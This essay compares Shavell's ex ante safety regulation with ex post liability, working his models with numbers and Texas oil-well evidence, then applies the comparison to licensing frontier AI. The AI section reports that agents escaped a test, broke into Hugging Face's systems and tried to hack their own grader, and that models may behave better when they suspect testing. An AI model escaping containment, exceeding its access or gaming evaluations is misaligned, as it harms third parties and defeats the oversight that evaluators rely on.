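# Ex ante safety regulation versus ex post liability, from Shavell to frontier AI

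## The two instruments and Shavell's four criteria

Ex ante safety regulation and ex post liability are the two main legal means of controlling dangerous activities. Ex ante regulation sets safety requirements that a party must meet before or during an activity, whether or not harm occurs. Ex post liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, which victims enforce by suing. The usual starting point for choosing between them is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), in which the economist Steven Shavell proposed four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

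The law can address the risk of restaurant fires in two ways. It can require every restaurant to install sprinklers, send inspectors, and fine owners who don't comply, or it can require nothing in advance and let injured diners sue after a fire. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) gives an example in which sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the long-term chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire causes $100,000 of harm. Sprinklers are worth installing because they reduce expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) by $3,000, which is more than they cost. The question is which instrument will get owners to install them, and at what cost.

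Speeding tickets and corrective taxes are easy to confuse with these two instruments. A speeding ticket arrives after the act, but the driver pays it even if nobody was harmed, so it enforces ex ante regulation and is not a form of liability. A corrective tax charges a party for the expected harm of its conduct, whether or not harm follows. The state has to estimate the risk to set such a tax. Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that the state doesn't need this estimate under liability, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs.

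### The goal and the two rules of liability

Shavell judges both instruments by one standard, the sum of what people spend on care and the accident losses that they can still expect. The lower the sum, the better. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this with an accident that would cause a loss of 100:

| Level of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
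|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more and saves only 2.

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Its expected cost therefore equals the total in the last column, and it chooses moderate care to keep that cost down. Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the courts set reasonable care at the moderate level, a party that meets it spends 3 and owes no damages, while a party that takes no care expects to pay 15, so the party again chooses moderate care. Courts ordinarily apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is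 negligent if the precaution it left out would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

After moderate care, an expected loss of 10 remains. The injurer bears it under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence. Under a negligence rule, an activity therefore costs the injurer 3 but costs society 13, so people will do too much of it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, counts this among the reasons why the Hand test is less efficient than its admirers expect. Regulation usually leaves the same gap between private and social cost. In an example from Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a rule that makes a factory fit smoke scrubbers does not normally limit how much the factory produces.

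### Who knows more about the risk

Suppose that someone chops down a tree in the backyard and it hits the neighbour's garage. The example is from Shavell's (1983) working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the mathematical companion to the four criteria. The person cutting down the tree can see how it leans and how near the garage is. No agency could know this about every tree in every yard, so it would have to write one rule for all of them, which would demand too much care of some owners and too little of others. Liability leaves the decision with the person who has the information and gives them a reason to use it, because they may have to pay for the garage.

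This advantage is clearest under strict liability, where the court needs only to measure the damage. Under negligence, the court must also work out what care was reasonable, so it needs some of the knowledge the regulator lacked, but only for one tree.

The right way to pasteurise milk, by contrast, is easy for an authority to find out, so little is lost by writing it into a rule. Some dangers, such as driving fast past a school, are common knowledge. Others are so technical that an agency may understand them better than the firms do. Shavell includes many environmental and health risks among these, since assessing them can take medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise, though he does not claim that regulators are better informed about everything they regulate. If firms underestimate a danger, the threat of liability will deter them too little, and a regulator who knows the true risk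 can correct this with a standard.

In the 2012 paper, Shavell weakens this argument for regulation. Expert regulators could publish their standards and leave the courts to enforce them through negligence suits, since courts already tend to find a party negligent if it broke a regulation. A dairy, for example, can follow a published temperature standard without understanding bacteriology. An agency's expertise is therefore a good reason for it to write standards, but by itself gives little reason for it to check compliance before harm occurs. The case for checking in advance depends more on the next two criteria.

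### Whether the injurer could pay

A dam that collapses can do far more damage than its owner can pay for. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, and the term covers large firms as well as poor individuals. An owner with $10 million loses the same $10 million whether the flood does $10 million of damage or $1 billion, and so has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond $10 million. Shavell's other examples include hotel fires, explosions and nuclear accidents. This criterion favours regulation in all of these cases.

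In the restaurant example, an owner who could pay the full $100,000 faces expected liability of $4,000 without sprinklers and will spend $2,000 on them to avoid it. If the owner has only $10,000, expected liability falls to $400, which is too little to justify installing them. A sprinkler rule still works on this owner if inspection is certain, because any fine above $2,000 is enough and the owner can pay it. But limited assets make regulation more expensive. If inspections are random and the largest collectable fine is $10,000, inspectors must visit at least one restaurant in five. A party's wealth matters much less where it must meet the standard before operating, as in Shavell's 1983 model.

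The law can restore the case for liability in several ways. It can hold a richer party responsible for a poorer one, as it does with employers and their employees. It can bar parties with few assets from the activity, though this also shuts out some whose work is worth the risk. It can also make liability insurance compulsory. Shavell favours compulsory insurance when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and set premiums to match. When they cannot, full cover makes the problem worse, because the customer no longer loses anything by being careless. Judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy such cover voluntarily. Someone with $10,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 is paying premiums to cover $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

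The choice of liability rule matters here too. Suppose the injurer in the table above has assets of 40 and could cause a loss of 100. Under strict liability, moderate care costs 3 but lowers the expected payment only from 6 to 4, so the injurer takes no care. Under negligence, the same spending removes the whole expected payment of 6, so the injurer takes moderate care. In this example, strict liability no longer induces moderate care when assets fall below 60, whereas negligence induces it until they fall below 20. A moderate shortage of assets is therefore a weaker argument for regulation where negligence is the rule.

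### Whether anyone would sue

A worker's lung cancer may come from the workplace, medical x-rays or nothing that anyone did. Shavell uses this example to show how an injurer with ample assets can still escape paying. The harm may be impossible to trace, appear so many years later that the evidence has gone, or be spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. A firm that expects to pay for half of the cancers it causes will take care as if it caused half as many. An inspector can measure the dust in a factory without having to prove what made anyone ill, so regulation has the advantage on this criterion wherever causes are obscure.

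Shavell's third criterion, the chance that an injurer escapes suit, favours liability where victims can easily tell who harmed them. A neighbour whose garage is hit knows what hit it and will bring a claim without help from the state, but people who breathe in an odourless carcinogen may not know that they have a claim.

In principle, a court could make up for the missing lawsuits by raising damages. Shavell (2008) explains in the *New Palgrave* dictionary entry *Liability for Accidents* that if injurers pay for only one harm in four, multiplying damages by four makes the expected payment equal the harm again. But the court must then have some idea of how many cases go unpunished, and the injurer must be able to pay four times the harm. Raising damages would do little in a case like widespread exposure to asbestos, where full compensation for the known victims might already exceed a firm's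 assets.

### What each system costs to run

Liability starts with an advantage in running costs because courts and lawyers are needed only after harm occurs, while inspectors must also visit restaurants that would never have burned. In the extreme case where proper care removes the danger entirely, the threat of liability costs nothing to maintain because there are no accidents to sue over.

Shavell calculates this for the sprinkler example. Suppose it costs either a regulator or a court $500 to verify whether a restaurant has sprinklers. Inspecting every restaurant then costs $500 per restaurant. Under negligence, owners install sprinklers, but 1% of restaurants have a fire anyway. Courts examine only those, so the average cost is $5 per restaurant. Regulators can narrow the gap by inspecting at random. With a fine of $100,000, a 2% chance of inspection is just enough to make owners spend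 the $2,000 on sprinklers, and the average cost of inspection drops to $10 per restaurant.

Negligence is still cheaper, and this does not depend on a favorable choice of numbers. An owner who leaves out the sprinklers raises the chance of a court inquiry from 1% to 4%. That 4% chance deters owners from leaving them out, and because they comply, society pays for inquiries into only 1% of restaurants. Inspections must cover 2% even when every owner complies. Shavell then tries figures that seem less favorable to negligence, with sprinklers reducing the chance of fire from 8% to 5%. A suit after every fire would now mean examining 5% of restaurants, but deterrence does not require that many suits. If a quarter of fires lead to one, an owner without sprinklers faces a 2% chance of paying, which is enough to deter, and courts examine only 1.25% of restaurants.

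For the proof, Shavell explicitly assumes that courts and inspectors make no mistakes, that injurers can pay, and that a court's inquiry costs the same as an inspector's. The last assumption is doubtful. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. If a court needed $5,000 to settle the sprinkler question, the average cost under negligence would be $50 per restaurant, well below the $500 for inspecting every restaurant but five times the cost of random inspection. Regulation can also be cheaper where anyone can see whether a firm complies, as with the height of a smokestack, or where steady pollution affects millions of people and courts would have to measure each person's loss.

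Liability's advantage is largest for very rare accidents, where regulators would spend heavily on rules and checks but seldom prevent anything. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in a US National Academy of Engineering volume, reaches the same conclusion. But some very rare accidents, such as dam failures, are also ruinous. For these, the criterion of running costs favours liability, while that of ability to pay favours regulation.

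Since courts examine only the few cases in which something went wrong, they can examine them closely. For example, a court would ask whether a restaurant had hung paper decorations too near its halogen lamps. New York City's fire code covers decorations near open flames, but apparently not near lamps. Shavell concludes that compliance with regulation should not protect a party from a negligence claim, because regulators never considered most of the precautions that a court might.

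### How well the law fits, and what the framework omits

Shavell argues that the choices societies have made between the two instruments are, "when broadly viewed, socially rational". The law leaves ordinary accidents between neighbours or strangers mainly to liability, and in these cases the parties know the risk, can usually pay (often through insurance) and are easy to identify. Heavily regulated activities tend to involve large losses, untraceable harm or specialised knowledge. In the working paper, Shavell adds that most risky activities are subject to both instruments and that regulators usually set only minimum requirements. Both points are consistent with the formal result that using the two instruments together is often best.

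Shavell offers this tentatively, because many other influences shape the law, notably pressure from interest groups, and legislators seldom explicitly calculate costs and benefits. He is not surprised that people call some regulation onerous and some lax. The evidence is also thin, since it consists of familiar examples that fit the theory, with no count of those that do not. And because the criteria have no weights, they cannot settle a case in which they conflict without some estimate of how much care each instrument would produce. A nuclear plant is such a case. Liability is favored because the operator may know the plant better than any agency does and because accidents are rare, but the possible harm exceeds any operator's assets and the resulting cancers would be hard to trace, which both favor regulation.

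Shavell's four criteria do not include errors by courts. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistaken verdicts make lawsuits unpredictable, and that this risk keeps firms out of useful activities. They propose that regulators set standards in advance and that, in some situations, compliance rule out liability entirely. This contradicts Shavell's view that compliance should not be a defence, and the disagreement is largely about how often courts misjudge negligence.

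Shavell's framework does not treat compensating victims as a goal in itself. He argues that insurance compensates them much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so if society did not need to deter carelessness, it would do best to abolish liability and rely on insurance. This argument assumes that victims have insurance. Shavell also sets aside the distribution of wealth because taxes and transfers can correct it, but he concedes that this reasoning fails if governments do not use them that way.

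Shavell accepts that people care a good deal about corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer should make good the harm to the victim, but for convenience he usually leaves fairness out of his analysis. Some legal scholars think that leaving it out misdescribes the law itself. According to Alex Stein (2017), in *The Domain of Torts*, courts weigh costs against benefits only when the risky activity benefits the public. When the benefit is purely private, someone who exposes others to a risk that those others do not impose in return must pay for the harm, however valuable the activity was to them.

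## Shavell's model, worked with numbers

The four criteria don't determine how much care each instrument would produce. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) works this out mathematically, accounting for knowledge of the risk, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, but not running costs.

### How each instrument goes wrong

A party spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. An accident causes harm h. Parties differ in how much harm they could cause, and each knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h varies across the whole group. For each party, ideal care is the x that minimises the cost of care plus expected harm:

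x + p(x)h

At that point, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. The ideal level of care rises with the harm a party could cause.

Now suppose that liability is strict, that victims sue with probability q, and that the party has assets of y. After a successful suit it pays h if it can, and otherwise everything it has. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. This is the formula for ideal care with q·min(h, y) in place of h, so the party takes the care that would be ideal if it could cause only that smaller harm. Take a party that could cause $100,000 of harm, has $60,000, and faces a 50% chance of suit. It will be as careful as it ought to be if it could cause only $30,000. The shortfall in care that results when a party expects to pay for only part of the harm is a diluted incentive. More dangerous parties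 still take more care than less dangerous ones, but only up to the point where h reaches y. Beyond that, additional danger makes no difference to them.

Under regulation, a party must spend at least a set amount on care, s, before it may operate, so its assets and the chance of a lawsuit no longer affect how much care it takes. Since the regulator cannot tell the parties apart, the best single standard is the care that would be ideal for a party posing the average harm. This is too much for safer parties and too little for more dangerous ones, which have no reason to exceed it.

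Regulation alone therefore beats liability alone when lawsuits are unlikely enough, when assets are low enough, or when the parties are so alike that one standard suits nearly all of them. Otherwise liability alone is better. Under joint use, parties must meet a minimum standard and are also liable for harm. Each party then spends the minimum or the amount that the threat of liability would induce, whichever is higher.

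### The example

In Shavell's numerical example, the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(-x/10), where x is the dollars spent on care, so every extra $10 of care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63%. The harm, h, is equally likely to be any whole thousand from $10,000 to $100,000. Ideal care is 10 times the natural logarithm of h/10. A party that could cause $10,000 of harm should spend $69.08, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, and one that could cause $100,000 should spend $92.10, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance. If every party took ideal care, the average social cost (care plus expected harm) would be $94.62.

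The average harm is $55,000, so the best single standard is $86.12, and the average cost under regulation alone is $96.12. Parties that could cause little harm account for more of the excess cost than parties that could cause great harm. A party that could cause only $10,000 of harm costs society $87.94, almost $9 more than necessary. For a party that could cause $100,000, the excess is about $2.20.

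Shavell compares this with liability under three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The average costs below follow from the formulas:

| Assets | Chance of suit | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Joint use | Best minimum under joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

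When parties can pay for most of the harm and victims usually sue, the cost under liability is within 11 cents of the ideal. When assets are $60,000 and half of the victims sue, liability costs almost $5 more than the ideal, and regulation is clearly better. For assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, Shavell reports that liability alone beats regulation alone, but under these formulas regulation is ahead by five cents, which is nearly a tie. Using liability and regulation together is better than using either alone.

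### Why the minimum falls when liability backs it up

If regulation is the only instrument, lowering the standard below $86.12 makes every party less careful. When liability also applies, lowering the standard affects only the safer parties, because liability already pushes the others to take more care than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set the standard to suit the safer parties and rely on the threat of lawsuits for the rest.

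When the best minimum is below the regulation-only standard, it equals the ideal care for the average party among those it still constrains. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, the best minimum is $76, which constrains parties that could cause up to $30,000 of harm. Their average potential harm is $20,000, for which ideal care is $76.01. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best minimum falls to $70 and constrains only parties that could cause $10,000, $11,000 or $12,000 of harm, because liability already leads the others to take at least that much care.

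The minimum should be higher than $69.08, the ideal care for the safest party. Raising it slightly above that level adds almost no net cost for the safest party, because near the ideal, a little extra care reduces expected harm by almost as much as it costs. Every other party that the minimum constrains was taking too little care, so society gains from the increase.

With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, liability never induces anyone to spend more than $80.06 on care. Liability is therefore too weak to make up for a lower standard, so the regulator should keep the standard at $86.12, and lawsuits then have no effect on care.

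Shavell concludes that joint use is generally advantageous, but in this example the gains are small. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, adding the $70 minimum to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per party. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance, adding the $76 minimum saves 13 cents. If checking a party's compliance cost more than 13 cents, liability alone would be better in both cases. Shavell estimates that about three parties in 10,000 would have accidents under liability, and uses an illustrative figure of $200 in legal costs per accident, which comes to six cents per party. The model is therefore a stronger argument for joint use where inspection is cheap or where parties cause harms much larger than they can pay for.

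### Why compliance should not bar lawsuits

Suppose the law barred suits against any party that met the minimum. With the $76 minimum, no party would have a reason to spend more than $76, however dangerous it was. The average cost would rise from $96.04 to about $103.52, which is higher than under either instrument alone. With the $70 minimum, it would rise from $94.73 to about $120. These minimums are low only because liability is expected to make most parties exceed them, so granting immunity for compliance removes the reason for setting them low.

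A regulator could respond by raising the standard to $86.12, but that would be the same as regulation alone, which demands too much care from safe parties and too little from dangerous ones. In the model, immunity is harmless only where liability was already too weak to affect care. Shavell notes that the law generally matches this result, since meeting regulatory requirements does not make a party immune from liability. The regulator here fully understands how care works but cannot tell which parties are dangerous, so this reasoning is separate from Shavell's later point that regulators overlook many precautions.

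### A danger that only the regulator understands

So far, each party has known exactly how much harm it could cause. In an extension of the model, the harm has two parts. Only the party knows the part that depends on its own circumstances, and only the regulator knows the part that is common to all parties. For example, many factories might use a chemical that is more toxic than they realise. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell the parties what it knows, because the information is too complex or technical.

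In the numerical version, the private part is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $90,000, and the common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The parties know that these three values are equally likely, so they expect the common part to average $10,000. They have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued.

If the common danger is actually $20,000, the parties underestimate it, which adds to the shortfall in care caused by their diluted incentive. The ideal average cost is now $96.82. Liability alone costs $97.66, regulation alone costs $97.80 with a standard of $87.80, and joint use costs $97.26 with a minimum of $81. Because the regulator knows the actual danger, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81, and joint use saves 40 cents per party over liability alone, compared with a tenth of a cent in the basic example.

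If the common danger turns out to be zero, the parties have overestimated it. Liability alone then makes them careful enough, so the best minimum is zero. A regulator's knowledge of the danger therefore justifies stricter standards only when the parties underestimate it. Even at $20,000, regulation alone is slightly worse than liability alone, because the regulator still cannot see the differences between parties.

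### Uncertainty about what the courts will require

Liability can fail even when victims always sue and firms can always pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, study this case under a negligence rule, assuming that a firm doesn't know in advance what level of care a court will consider reasonable.

An extra dollar of care reduces the expected harm, which matters to such a firm only to the extent that a court might find it negligent. It also reduces the chance of that finding. Suppose the firm takes ideal care and thinks it has an even chance of being found negligent if there is an accident. The last dollar of care reduces expected harm by a dollar, but this reduction saves the firm only 50 cents in expected damages. The firm will spend the dollar only if the lower chance of a negligence finding is worth at least another 50 cents.

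A firm that is very unsure what the court will require takes too little care, because spending another dollar barely reduces its chance of being found liable. If it is only slightly unsure, it takes too much care, because a few more dollars will make it almost safe from liability. Suppose that, for the party in Shavell's example that could cause $55,000 of harm, the court's standard follows a bell curve centred on the ideal spending on care, $86.12. The party takes too much care if the standard deviation is below about $8, and too little if it is above.

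In the 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little. They add a regulatory minimum and assume that courts will never accept less care than it requires. Raising the minimum rules out the most lenient standards a court might have set, so the firm always becomes more careful. This helps if the firm was taking too little care and does harm if it was taking too much. In Shavell's model, by contrast, a minimum has no effect on a party that already exceeds it. Both models still imply that a minimum used alongside liability should be lower than the one that would be best for regulation alone.

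The proof in the 1990 article was incomplete. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed it by adding a mild assumption. Schmitz (2000) raises a more serious objection in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. The regulator in the 1990 article's model knows the ideal level of care and could simply require it, so the model does not explain why society should use liability at all.

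### Does joint use depend on courts setting damages too low?

Schmitz also challenges Shavell's model, which assumes that a party pays only for the harm it caused. Schmitz proves that if courts instead raise damages to make up fully for the victims who never sue, and all parties have the same assets, using regulation and liability together is never better than using the more effective one alone.

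In the worked example, with assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, raising damages this way makes liability ideal for every party that could cause up to $45,500 of harm. The average cost of liability alone falls from $96.17 to $95.56, below the $96.04 cost of joint use. A minimum standard could now only force safe parties to overspend. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, liability alone still costs $98.11, and regulation alone remains best.

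Such damages are hard to calculate, and this result also depends on parties being equally rich. When wealth varies, using regulation and liability together can help again, even if damages are calculated perfectly. The minimum standard controls poor parties, on whom liability has little effect, while liability leads many rich parties to exceed the standard. Regulators could avoid the need for both by setting a strict standard for poor parties and none for rich ones, though Schmitz observes that this might violate equal protection. The case for joint use is therefore strongest in industries where small, poorly funded firms operate alongside large ones.

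### Evidence from Texas oil wells

The Texas oil and gas industry is like this. In the years before 2002, a fifth of its producers had annual revenue below about $27,000, while the largest earned more than $2 billion. An abandoned well can contaminate groundwater, and a small producer could escape the cost by going bankrupt. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used a change in Texas law to test whether being able to escape costs this way affected how firms behaved.

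Texas's 2001 law required producers to post a bond or buy insurance against environmental damage. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers based premiums on each driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs. The requirement took effect for each firm when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and firms couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet.

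Among firms already producing before 1997, 28.3% of the smallest fifth left the industry in the year the bond requirement took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Across all firms, Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. Production by the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% once they needed a bond. The same comparison for the three years on either side shows no clear effect.

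Safety also improved. Departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells (wells abandoned without being sealed) per lease operated, and 76% fewer among the smallest 80% of firms. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on production because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law, and other things may have changed at the same time. Using Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51%. Boomhower also checked the other rules Texas introduced for the industry in 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural.

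The results support Shavell's claim that low assets dilute the incentive to take care. The effects were concentrated among small firms, and the American Economic Association reports no meaningful change in violations by large ones. The improvement came partly from firms taking more care and partly from some of the worst operators leaving and production moving to larger firms with better records. Shavell's model omits the second effect because it takes the set of parties as given.

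The model also treats a party's assets as fixed, but firms can choose who will hold a liability. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, examines hundreds of thousands of transfers of oil and gas wells between firms in four states from 1992 to 2023, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Low-producing wells often passed from high-value firms to smaller ones with little capital, and recently transferred wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed. Sealing a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000, so a seller can save a lot by passing the obligation to a firm that may never meet it. Some firms may instead sell because the buyer has lower operating costs, and the transfers alone do not show which motive is more common.

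## Permissionless innovation and the case for licensing frontier AI

Shavell compares ways of making people careful in activities that the law already permits. In the dispute over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the first question is whether a developer should need official approval before it trains or releases a model. Supporters of licensing compare AI models to aircraft and drugs. Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has argued for more than a decade against making inventors ask permission.

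### Thierer's premises and the objections to them

Thierer (2016) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they arise. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance should have to show that it would do serious harm. He opposes the precautionary principle, which makes inventors prove that their inventions are harmless.

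Thierer's case starts from how badly people predict the effects of technology. They remember vivid dangers and overlook their own ability to adapt, so rules written in advance often address problems that never arrive. But bad predictions can also miss real dangers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock mention epidemiologists who played down COVID-19 in early 2020, and the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off while the industry grew by about 25% a year. Thierer answers that people find out what is dangerous through trial and error, though this works only if they can survive the errors.

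He also argues that precaution has drawbacks that are easy to miss. If trying new things becomes more expensive, people try fewer of them, and existing hazards continue to do harm. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* gives the example of driverless cars, which it puts at roughly ten times safer than human drivers, so delaying them until they are perfect would lead to more deaths. Supporters of licensing also recognize the harm that delay can do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

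The main objection to this premise is that some harm is irreversible. People can still use a medicine that arrives late, but they can't undo a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. Thierer accepts that precaution, such as government restrictions on uranium and bazookas, might make sense against harm that is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He thinks it generally makes no sense against harm that is improbable or distant.

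An AI catastrophe would be irreversible, but experts disagree about how likely or how near it is. Thierer's conditions therefore conflict, and like Shavell's criteria, they are not weighted. He leaves such decisions to benefit-cost analysis, which can favour precaution even when disaster is unlikely. A 1% chance of $1 trillion of harm is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a safeguard that removed the danger would be worth up to that amount. Thierer adds that precaution can also create catastrophic risks. Amodei, for example, worries that authoritarian states would lead in AI if careful developers stopped. This is a good reason not to halt development altogether, but a weaker reason not to test a few models before release.

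Thierer's third premise is that established interests use regulation for their own benefit. Firms that sell older products exploit fear of newer ones, and taxi commissions across the United States tried to keep out Uber and Lyft. Recent events give some support to his distrust of agencies, although the pressure in this case is political. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be independent, answer informally to an office of the White House.

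But without an effective agency, the companies set their own limits. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) argues that they cannot be trusted to do so, because competition for customers and investors rewards the firms that take the most risk. Thierer would rely instead on education, social pressure, voluntary self-regulation and the courts.

### Courts as the remedy of last resort

The last premise is that courts and existing law can correct harm afterwards. On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2016), Thierer called ex post measures, especially lawsuits under the common law, "typically superior" to rules made in advance. He has mostly defended existing remedies rather than called for AI developers to face more liability. His book has a section on protecting online intermediaries from "punishing liability". The R Street essay accepts that developers should be liable when a defective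 system causes tangible injury, but rejects "broad-based new liability schemes".

The strongest evidence against this premise comes from the same essay. It puts lawyers' fees and administration at 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of American tort costs, well above the 50 cents or more implied by the estimates Shavell cites. It adds that arbitration clauses keep many consumer disputes out of court, and that class action rules make it hard to combine small claims. If so, developers have less incentive to take care. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that courts are also too slow to keep up with AI, and that delay is already shaping outcomes.

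R Street proposes to fill the gap with general consumer and civil rights law, disclosure requirements that increase with risk, industry standards, and cheap ways to settle common disputes. These would help with ordinary complaints but offer little deterrence against a disaster.

R Street also argues that a vague legal duty of care would make developers too cautious. In Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's model, this happens only when firms are slightly unsure what a court will require. Firms that are very unsure take too little care, and nobody yet knows what courts will count as reasonable care in training a frontier model. R Street's argument is stronger if uncertainty drives developers out of useful work altogether, a possibility Kolstad and colleagues do not model.

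Thierer's recent statements are mostly about which government should make the rules. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, he told a House subcommittee that American developers risk being squeezed between overzealous European regulation and excessive state and local mandates. He wants federal law to override state AI rules. R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* quotes his prediction that 2026 would bring a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting state chatbot policies.

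### What licensing would require

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licensing scheme, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose developer plans to use more than a set amount of computing power in training.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before training | The developer submits details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of its capabilities. The regulator verifies safety and security measures, then authorises training. |
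| During training | The regulator monitors progress and lists the conditions for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. |
| After training | The developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list. |
| After release | The developer keeps to the permitted uses and maintains the required safety and security measures. |

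Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a narrower plan, in which qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If the tests showed that a model posed unacceptable risk, the government could block its release.

A rule that applied only at release would miss some accidents, such as the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Certified Safe* proposes rules that start before training, which would close this gap in theory, but it lists unsanctioned use inside the developer's own company among the hardest violations to prevent.

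Advocates of licensing think that liability fails when the danger is hidden. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a strep medicine that the S.E. Massengill Company put on sale in 1937. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and over 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Thierer could count this as society learning from error, but the lesson came only after those deaths, and a comparable error with AI might do far more harm.

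Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability on its own is inadequate for frontier AI and partly "perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Liability could backfire, for example, because a developer that searches thoroughly for dangers creates records that plaintiffs can later use to show that it knew about them, so under a negligence rule it might do better not to search. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate.

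Shavell makes a similar argument for safety standards when firms underestimate a danger, but the argument holds only if the regulator knows more about the danger than the firms do.

### Who knows more about a frontier model

The developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and which safeguards it left out. A government may know more about particular threats, such as what an attacker would need to build a biological weapon, but the developer knows more about most questions concerning the model itself. Under Shavell's first criterion, that advantage favours liability. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. He says Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws for this reason, since legislators in 2023 and 2024 might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

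Weil (2025) concludes in *The case for AI liability* that licensing demands too much of regulators, who would have to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts still disagree about both. Strict liability does not require that judgment. *Certified Safe* acknowledges much of the difficulty, listing among its unsolved problems how to write requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release and how to design reliable experiments to test them.

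Testing models for safety has become harder as they have improved. Models sometimes state that they are being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. Developers face these problems in their own tests too, so they know more than the state about what they did but have much less of an advantage in predicting what the model will do.

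Outside evaluators can narrow the information gap between developer and state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, access similar to that of employees, so they could examine how the company trains models as well as the finished products. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 2026.

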